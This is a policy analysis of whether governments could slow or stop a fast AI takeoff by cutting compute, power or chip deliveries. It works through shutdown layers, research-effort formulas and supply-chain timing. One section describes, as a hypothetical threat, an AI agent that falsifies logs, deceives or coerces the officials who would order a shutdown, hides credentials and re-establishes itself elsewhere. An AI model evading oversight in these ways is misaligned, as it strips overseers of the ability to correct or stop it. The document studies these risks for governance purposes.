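# Compute, electricity and chip supply as ways for governments to intervene in a fast AI takeoff

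## What a fast takeoff still needs from the physical world

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. Most arguments that a fast takeoff could happen describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates even though the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

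*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, explains how a fast takeoff could happen. Companies already use AI to write code, analyze papers and generate training data. If a later system could handle the whole cycle, from choosing a question to running the experiment to training the next model, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Every improvement they found would make them better at finding the next. Diminishing returns would slow this process, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought compares the two effects using the historical record of software progress. It concludes, with many caveats about its model, that the feedback plausibly outweighs the diminishing returns and that dramatically better systems could follow within months.

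Legislatures and courts rarely finish anything in that time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the concern that the world would have to handle the resulting problems much faster than human institutions can, with no time for long deliberation or learning from mistakes. Laws already in force could also fail. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, which applies duties or bans to models trained with more than a set number of operations. For example, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, the EU's AI Act puts its strictest reporting duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a threshold goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient, because the same amount of computing then yields more capability.

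One reply is that somebody can always shut the AI down. President Trump said that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). In July 2026, two US congressmen introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down a process that people believe is contributing to a harmful event, and compares it with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants.

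### The argument from physical dependence

Spelled out, the reply has three premises:

1. AI research runs on chips, including research that AI does by itself.
2. The chips that matter are few in kind, concentrated and visible, so a state can find them.
3. A state can cut them off in less time than the takeoff needs.

If all three conditions hold, the state can slow or stop AI work by restricting a physical or contractual input.

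Chips are the least controversial physical requirement for a fast takeoff. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI, and researchers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy to other hardware. Inference is running a finished model. Automated AI research would need compute for inference, to run the AI researchers, and for training, to test most of their ideas. Forethought names two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. It thinks both have plausible workarounds.

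A software intelligence explosion by definition needs no additional chips, so halting all chip sales would not affect it. Forethought writes that if such an explosion is possible, hardware constraints are irrelevant to AI becoming very powerful very quickly. That is true of constraints on hardware growth, but the process still needs the chips it started with. To exploit this dependence, a government would have to take away running hardware, which is much more drastic than freezing the supply.

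*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard source for the claim that a state can find and control the chips. It compares compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable because training and deployment often require thousands of specialized chips in a building with heavy cooling and power equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, satellites can pick out such sites in any country, and a search for them could by itself locate most high-end AI chips.

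Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. No one can restrict an algorithm this way once it has been published. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications.

Finally, a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors in the figures that Sastry and colleagues use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. These market shares are several years old, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such facts can change.

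Training a frontier model without data centers would be hard. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, reports an estimate that training one on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful decentralized training run had reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips in scattered places rather than consumer devices. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether American authorities could shut off an AI's electricity, points out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

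The argument is weakest on speed, and the four properties do little to show that governments could act fast enough. Sastry and colleagues had slower policies in mind, such as an international chip registry and required reports from cloud providers, which would take months or years to set up. The power to exclude users from a chip also belongs to whoever holds it, usually a company. The state has to act through that company, so it needs legal authority, an order and someone willing to carry it out.

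In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward while it is confined to data centers, but perhaps infeasible once it has spread widely across personal computers. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut power to an escaped system. Even a shutdown that a technician could carry out in minutes may therefore take a government weeks to do lawfully.

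### One workload, six layers

Consider who could stop a developer that runs several thousand copies of its best model as automated researchers on rented chips. Each copy edits training code, launches a small training run and reads the results.

The developer could stop the system with a command, since it controls the weights and the accounts. This is the fastest and most precise way, and a government can press the developer to do it. In June 2026, according to the podcast ChinaTalk, a leading model went offline in a single day after a government letter. But withdrawing a model from customers need not end research inside the company. Colgan and colleagues also list ways a willing developer could fail. The system may conceal what it is doing, it may hold credentials that no human knows about, and copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control.

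A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer can close the account or disconnect the machines without the developer's consent. But the provider may not know what the developer is running. Outside observers can't tell which models run in a data center full of AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues point out that finding out would require owners to monitor and report how people use the computers, which would clearly reduce privacy.

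The data center's operator, which may be the cloud provider or a landlord that leases it space, can switch off the racks. If the operator refuses or nobody can reach it, a court order could resolve the problem, but only after a delay. A state might instead order network companies to cut the building's connections, but it would have to reach many private parties, and the building could stay online if one path were missed. Cutting the connections would also work poorly against this workload, because chips that exchange data only inside the building can keep computing without the internet.

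A government could also have the electric utility disconnect a data center from the grid. Colgan and colleagues make this the last step in their escalating series of responses, as the costliest and least precise. It may also not shut the data center down immediately. In two recent events, on-site power (generators, batteries or power plants that work without the grid) kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection.

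By this point, the chip designer has normally sold its chips and has no part in running them. Remote disablement would change that by letting the designer stop a chip from a distance, either by sending a command or by refusing to renew a permission the chip needs. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave data center restrictions their highest grade for technological readiness and gave controls built into the hardware their lowest, which is for ideas that lack even functional prototypes.

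The bottom layer is the chip factory, which uses ASML's machines. The campaign group PauseAI reports in *building the pause button* that remote kill switches already exist at this layer, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Using them would stop the production of new chips, but it wouldn't affect the developer's several thousand researchers, because their chips left the factory long ago.

Supply-chain concentration figures overstate how much control governments would have over a fast takeoff. Concentration is greatest in chip design, fabrication and lithography, where companies mostly control new supply, meaning chips still being made, shipped or sold. A takeoff that lasts weeks would run on AI chips already installed in data centers, and an actor may have more in storage. Cutting off new supply would not remove either.

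The six layers are not independent safeguards against a system that resists, because a capable AI could itself cause them to fail. Colgan and colleagues observe that it could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data. In their illustration, an AI agent built for commercial cyber operations breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks. The firm running it notices nothing because the agent falsifies the firm's logs. The developer of the underlying model has licensed it out and has no control over the agent. Two of the upper layers have therefore failed before anyone tries to shut the agent down.

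### Response time, reach and hold time

A lever can be quick and still useless, or powerful and too late. Three quantities decide whether it works.

Response time is the total time needed to notice a danger, decide on an order and carry it out. It has to be shorter than the dangerous window, which runs from the first detectable sign of the takeoff until a stop would no longer help, for instance because copies of the weights are already elsewhere. Reach is the share of the relevant compute that the lever can stop. It has to be large enough that the dangerous work cannot continue on the remaining compute. Hold time is how long the stop lasts before the restricted work resumes by another route. The hold time needed depends on the purpose of the stop, since inspecting one suspicious model takes less time than negotiating a treaty.

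Some arithmetic shows how a takeoff changes the meaning of a delay. Suppose AI progress runs ten times faster than before, and a government needs 30 days to respond. By the time the order takes effect, the developer has made

10 × 30 = 300 days

of ordinary progress. Forethought estimates that at the pace of recent years the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months. Thirty days at that pace improve it by some 12 percent. Three hundred days improve it about threefold. The example holds the speed-up at ten, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would grow during the 30 days; shortages of compute could also hold it below ten.

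The delay also makes the order less effective. If efficiency roughly triples in the thirty days before an order stops 90 percent of the chips, the remaining 10 percent can do about as much work as 30 percent could at the start. Stopping 90 percent may then no longer be enough. This assumes that the efficiency gains carry over to smaller clusters, which they may not.

Improving the switch itself helps little while officials are slow to notice and decide. Suppose they take 20 of the 30 days to notice, 9 to decide and 1 to carry out the order. A switch that acts instantly would save 10 of the 300 days, while halving the time to notice would save 100. Deciding may be the hardest step to speed up. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

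Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reaches much the same breakdown by examining Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress, keep building chips, and each stand ready to destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats. Forethought asks whether a country could detect cheating quickly, destroy the hardware quickly, and be willing to do so. It worries most about willingness, since the attacker would expect to lose its own data centers in return, and even a few days of deliberation could be too long. A response that is fast enough for today's stock of chips may also be far too slow for a larger one. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to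 about two weeks.

A faster takeoff leaves governments less time to impose a halt, but a 60-day halt still gives a legislature 60 days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch" that can both shut down AI systems in response to urgent risks and sustain a worldwide halt that could last decades. A power cut might do the first but contribute little to the second. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

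## How much AI research slows when its computing power is cut

A government that orders a stop will probably miss some chips. If it shuts down 90 percent of a developer's chips, how much research continues on the other 10 percent depends on what the lost chips were doing and whether anything else can take over that work. Economists have a standard formula for such questions, and it also underlies most of the dispute over whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips.

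### Research effort from labor and compute

The formula has two inputs. Cognitive labor, L, is the work of having ideas, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute, K, is the computing power that runs the experiments. Together they produce research effort, F:

F = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

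If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes. A lab short of chips can then make up for it with more or better thinking, such as by choosing its experiments more carefully and stopping the hopeless ones early. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and neither is much use without the other. Extra researchers help less and less, and research effort can't exceed a ceiling set by the amount of compute. With a at 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.71, even an infinite number of researchers could raise research effort to only about six times its starting level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but doubling labor alone always produces less than twice the research effort.

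More research effort doesn't translate one for one into faster progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect the two with a second equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times the research effort only doubles the pace of progress.

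When AI systems do the research, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. If compute and labor are substitutes, this feedback can outweigh the diminishing returns. If they are complements, fixed compute eventually stops the feedback unless φ is above 1, meaning each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a constant human staff could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

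### Opposite results from one data set

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and a company that wants to keep costs down will shift toward whichever input is getting cheaper. The elasticity measures the size of that shift. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per employee, so the elasticity is 2.58 and the two inputs are strong substitutes.

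A second version of the estimate allows for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. K is now the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than raw compute, and equals the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without a matching increase in large experiments.

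The results differ because the two versions imply opposite price trends. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version uses the price of a single operation, which was falling, so the companies appear to have been replacing labor with compute as compute got cheaper. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly, so the companies appear to have kept buying compute because labor couldn't replace it.

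It is hard to say which version is right, and the data are thin. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from sources such as job postings. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout their data, even though that number is the input the second version is meant to study. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been steady, but it may not have been steady.

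Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of research and training. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

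### Would fixed compute stop an explosion?

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have argued that limited computing power would end a software intelligence explosion early. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, meaning how easily labor can replace computing power, so they borrow one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. They think a value like that would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument in order to answer it. In that reconstruction, an elasticity like manufacturing's would cap AI software progress at about six times its current pace, and estimates from other parts of the economy give caps between 2 and 100 times.

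Forethought thinks most of these caps are too low. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers using today's chips could shrink the experiments, tune every layer of the software and come up with much better ideas to test, while a washing-machine factory offers far fewer opportunities for such improvements. Forethought finds it implausible that all this would speed AI progress up less than tenfold.

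The manufacturing figures also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas in an explosion it would change by several orders of magnitude. The figures measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Over long periods, economies behave as if the elasticity were close to 1, perhaps because companies gradually reorganize around whatever they have plenty of. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize this way in days or weeks.

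The two sides disagree most sharply about experiments. Forethought argues that compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even when the supply of chips is fixed. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because, as Whitfill and Wu note, efficiency gains enlarge the frontier training run and the experiment budget in the same proportion.

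Forethought replies that for a decade training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, making near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That counts against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about a world with no new chips, because compute was growing rapidly the whole time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, yields much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with little. Estimates based on past data may therefore count as software progress some gains that depended on more hardware.

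Forethought's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute has little effect at first but a large one once automated labor reaches about 100,000 times the human contribution. Forethought gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

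Work from 2026 has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers who also worked on the Cunningham paper don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The Cunningham paper estimates that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by about 9 percent, while the feedback loop would need 15 percent to sustain itself. The 9 percent figure has been rising.

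Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran 200,000 simulations with compute and human labor held constant, and 49 percent of them ended in an explosion. He varied the elasticity from 0 to 0.83, and it accounted for only 2 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. By far the largest source of uncertainty, at 45 percent, was how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. The dispute over elasticity could still matter, because his elasticity describes how well some research tasks make up for others, and the only chips in his model are the ones that run AI researchers. He acknowledges that he leaves out experiment compute.

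*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, and it measures research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. Every participant, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone so that coding skill would not decide the outcome.

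Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the formula, judgment like this multiplies K, so it raises the ceiling as well as helping a lab approach it.

It isn't clear how far the result carries over to a frontier lab. The problems fit on one chip and gave quick, clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The benchmark also measures time saved on a single chip, which is different from getting by with fewer chips. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a structural component new to the literature. Models were getting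 better at tuning and combining known methods, and an intelligence explosion might need more than that.

A cleaner test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this to the AI companies but admit that it would be expensive. Using AI labor in place of human labor would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

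### How much time a state would have

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates software progress from the day a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that compute stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check it. The result depends on three unknowns. The first is the immediate speed-up in software progress, which Forethought puts between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. The second is whether progress then speeds up further or slows down, and the third is how much software can still improve before it reaches its limits.

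| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2, which could barely keep up a coherent page of text, came out three years before the first ChatGPT. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to hardware and half to software, so software alone would have to advance by six years' worth of its own progress to match three years of combined progress.

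Three years of progress in four months is nine times the recent pace, close to the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example of a 30-day response. If ten years of progress took four months, a 30-day response would come after two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. Forethought warns against trusting the exact figures, many of which are based on guesswork. The simulation also uses an elasticity of exactly 1, which assumes that one side of the bottleneck dispute is right.

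Chan and colleagues estimate a slower acceleration. They assume that progress is still at today's pace when AI research becomes fully automated, with software quality doubling in about 4.5 months, and calculate that each further doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If there are no bottlenecks, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. The main difference is that they include no initial jump in speed. That seems too cautious, because they also estimate that a single developer's chips could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level.

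### What a 90 percent cut would leave

Set a at 0.5, count research effort before the cut as 100 percent, and remove 90 percent of the compute. If the researchers are people, L stays at 1 while K falls to 0.1. For an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and the formula gives

F = [0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.5 × 1^0.5]^2 ≈ 0.43

so 43 percent of the research effort survives. With an elasticity of 0.2, only 12 percent does.

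If the researchers are AI systems running on the same chips, the cut removes nine-tenths of them too. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments both fall to a tenth, and since the formula scales proportionally, so does research effort, whatever the elasticity or the weight a. Shifting the remaining chips between researchers and experiments wouldn't help, because the best division of the full stock is also the best division of a tenth of it.

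| Elasticity | Research effort left if people do all the labor | If AI does half of it | If AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 12% | 10% |

AI companies are moving toward the right of this table. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI said in July 2026, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

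The elasticity therefore matters a great deal for whether an explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips, but much less for whether a cut would slow one down. Someone who thinks the elasticity is 0.2 should expect the same effect from a 90 percent cut at a fully automated lab as someone who thinks it is 2. They would disagree about the effect of a narrower order that stopped the experiments but left the AI researchers running, because the lab would then lose experiments but not researchers, as in the "people" column.

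Replacing lost experiments with extra thinking would also take compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no gain. They left the chips used for thinking out of the compute budget. After a cut, thinking and experiments would compete for the remaining compute.

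The numbers in the first column depend heavily on a, the weight on compute. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 forecasting project guessed they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That leaves 60 percent of the original pace, more than any elasticity allows when a is 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, it implies that a is only about 0.22. If a were two-thirds, which is closer to compute's share of spending, the same elasticity would leave 22 percent. Because human researchers don't need chips to think, these guesses are weak evidence about an automated lab.

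If a cut leaves a developer with 10 percent of its chips, its research could still run at more than 10 percent of the earlier pace, for two reasons. First, the developer could move chips from serving customers to research. If research used half of the chips before the cut and all of the surviving ones afterwards, it would keep 20 percent of its compute. Second, researchers may duplicate each other's work, which the exponent λ accounts for. If λ is 1, a tenth of the research effort gives a tenth of the pace. If λ is 0.5, about 32 percent of the pace remains, because the lost researchers were partly repeating each other's work.

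In an automated lab, this slowdown also applies to every later step, so the cut lengthens the whole explosion. With λ at 1, progress that would have taken four months takes 40. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7, and the same progress would then take 20 months. Chan and colleagues use 1.4, an average from three fields of AI research, and at that value it would take more than eight years. For a state planning a cut, this range matters more than the range for the elasticity. At all of these values, if the loop could sustain itself before the cut, it still can afterwards, only more slowly.

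The cut does not reduce algorithmic efficiency, A, so gains made before the order still offset part of it. If algorithms need only a tenth as much compute to run by then, research labor, L, is back at its starting level and only experiments are short of compute. Research effort is then between 12 and 43 percent of its original level, depending on the elasticity. If Forethought is right that the compute needed for experiments falls along with everything else, research effort is back at 100 percent. Once the chips return, the developer resumes with the best algorithms it had before the cut and any improvements it has found since.

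## Chips already installed compared with chips not yet delivered

A government can stop deliveries of new chips more easily than it can take away 90 percent of the chips a lab is already running. Stopping deliveries requires the cooperation of only a few sellers, and the United States has experience with this from restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. How much a halt in deliveries would slow a fast takeoff depends on how much compute is already installed and how quickly more is arriving.

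### From wafer to powered hall

An AI chip begins as a logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. TSMC prints dozens of dies on each silicon wafer, then spends one to four weeks testing the wafer and cutting it up. Advanced packaging then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies running. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers, which go into a data center hall with enough power and cooling to run them.

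| Step | Who dominates it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced capacity | Finished 8 to 14 weeks before the chip ships |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Needed 8 to 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Starts 6 to 10 weeks before the chip ships |
| Powered hall | Cloud companies and AI developers | Takes roughly 2 to 3.5 years, alongside the other steps |

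The first three ranges come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The building times come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which estimates that a project typically takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Some projects are much faster. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Chips usually arrive last. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December.

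How quickly a halt takes effect depends on where in the supply chain it falls. Only a ban on shipping finished chips would take effect within days. If TSMC stopped making AI wafers, finished chips would keep shipping for two or three months, or nearly four by an earlier estimate from Epoch AI. Nvidia also keeps stock, and in January 2026 it held finished products that had cost $8.8 billion to make and the same amount again in partly built ones. An embargo on new ASML machines would take even longer to have an effect, because existing factories could keep producing chips.

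For a longer halt, memory and packaging are more precise targets than wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers. Much of the remaining wafer supply went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Stopping all advanced wafers would therefore do great damage outside AI, while stopping HBM would affect almost only AI chips.

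### What a halt withholds

If the stock of compute grows G-fold a year, a halt lasting t years withholds

G^t − 1

as a share of the stock on the day the halt begins. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. For a one-month halt at that rate, the formula gives 2.5^(1/12) − 1, or about 8 percent.

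Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That figure uses an index of how well chips run agents, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. It is arguably the better figure for running automated researchers, since they are agents, but the lower figure may be more accurate for their experiments.

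| Length of halt | Withheld at 2.5-fold growth | Withheld at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 3% |
| One month | 8% | 14% |
| Three months | 26% | 46% |
| One year | 150% | 360% |

The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of compute at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If growth has continued at about the same rate, the total is now around 35 million. A one-week halt in deliveries would then withhold about 600,000 H100 equivalents, which is a large amount of hardware but less than 2 percent of what would keep running.

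The table applies a growth rate for sales to the whole stock. This is reasonable if sales grow at a steady rate, because the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's direct measure of the stock's growth is close to the table's rate, at 2.6-fold in a year. Estimates for other periods are higher, such as Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled during 2025. At that pace, a one-month halt would withhold about 10 percent.

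The calculation also assumes that chips start running as soon as they ship, that nobody retires old ones, and that an actor's share of new chips equals its share of existing ones. Real deliveries are less even. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. A developer about to fill a new site the size of Abilene could lose much more than 8 percent to a one-month halt.

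In a fully automated lab, where research effort is proportional to compute, a 30-day halt in chip deliveries at 2.5-fold annual growth reduces the month's research by about 4 percent, or roughly one day's work. Deliveries would have added about 8 percent more chips by the end of the month, but the loss is about half that because the chips would have arrived gradually. At 4.6-fold growth, the loss is about two days. Even at its recent pace, software progress adds about 12 percent in 30 days, which would more than make up for the chips withheld at 2.5-fold growth.

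A leading developer could also take over chips that others are using. Much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. OpenAI's share has been rising, and its computing power has been growing around fourfold a year. If a lab doubled its share of the existing stock by outbidding other tenants, it would gain as much compute as it would from nine months of ordinary deliveries.

A halt in chip deliveries would need to last two and a half years at the lower growth rate, or a year and a half at the higher one, to leave an actor with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Even then, the actor would still have all the chips it started with, except any that had broken.

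### How long a cut-off fleet stays useful

Breakdowns matter in a long halt because owners can't replace the chips that fail. Replacement schedules put a rough upper limit on the losses. Data center owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. If every replacement followed a breakdown, a fleet of evenly mixed ages would lose 1.4 to 2.8 percent of its chips a month, and half would still work after one and a half to three years.

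Actual losses are probably slower. Owners often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more computation per dollar and per watt. For leading chips, the median time between release and the last frontier model trained on them is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That figure partly reflects competition from newer chips, and no newer chips would arrive during a worldwide halt. Installed chips are also mostly new. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old.

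Software would keep improving in the meantime. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every six months, they would be eight times as efficient after 18 months. Half of the original fleet could then do about four times as much work as the whole fleet did at the start. A lab cut off from new chips would fall behind rivals that still received them, but it would probably not fall below its starting point for years.

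### Stockpiled compute

An actor that expects a supply cut can add to its stockpiled compute, meaning the chips it already holds, whether running or in storage. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls effectively closed that market. At eight stacks per chip, which is common in recent designs, that is enough memory for nearly 900,000 AI chips. If a legislature debated a halt in public for months, every buyer would have the same opportunity to stockpile.

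Smuggling adds to the stock of chips after export controls begin. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

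An export ban does apply to finished chips that the seller still holds. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock that it probably meant to sell to China. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this stock was roughly as large as the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

Few companies probably keep large reserves of idle chips, because storing them is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a new 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month, revenue its owner loses while the chips sit in a warehouse. Chips are also hard to get. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia has indicated world production could fall about $100 billion short of what its customers need next year. A government preparing for a cut-off might still stockpile chips.

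Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that chips could sit in storage waiting for power if buyers commit to fixed delivery dates and construction then runs late. In a takeoff lasting weeks, nobody could build a new data hall in time, so most of these chips would be useless unless their owner installed them in an existing hall in place of older ones. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, so a hall full of A100s could roughly triple its output on the same electricity by switching to B200s, if its cooling and racks could take the new machines.

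### What the controls on China show

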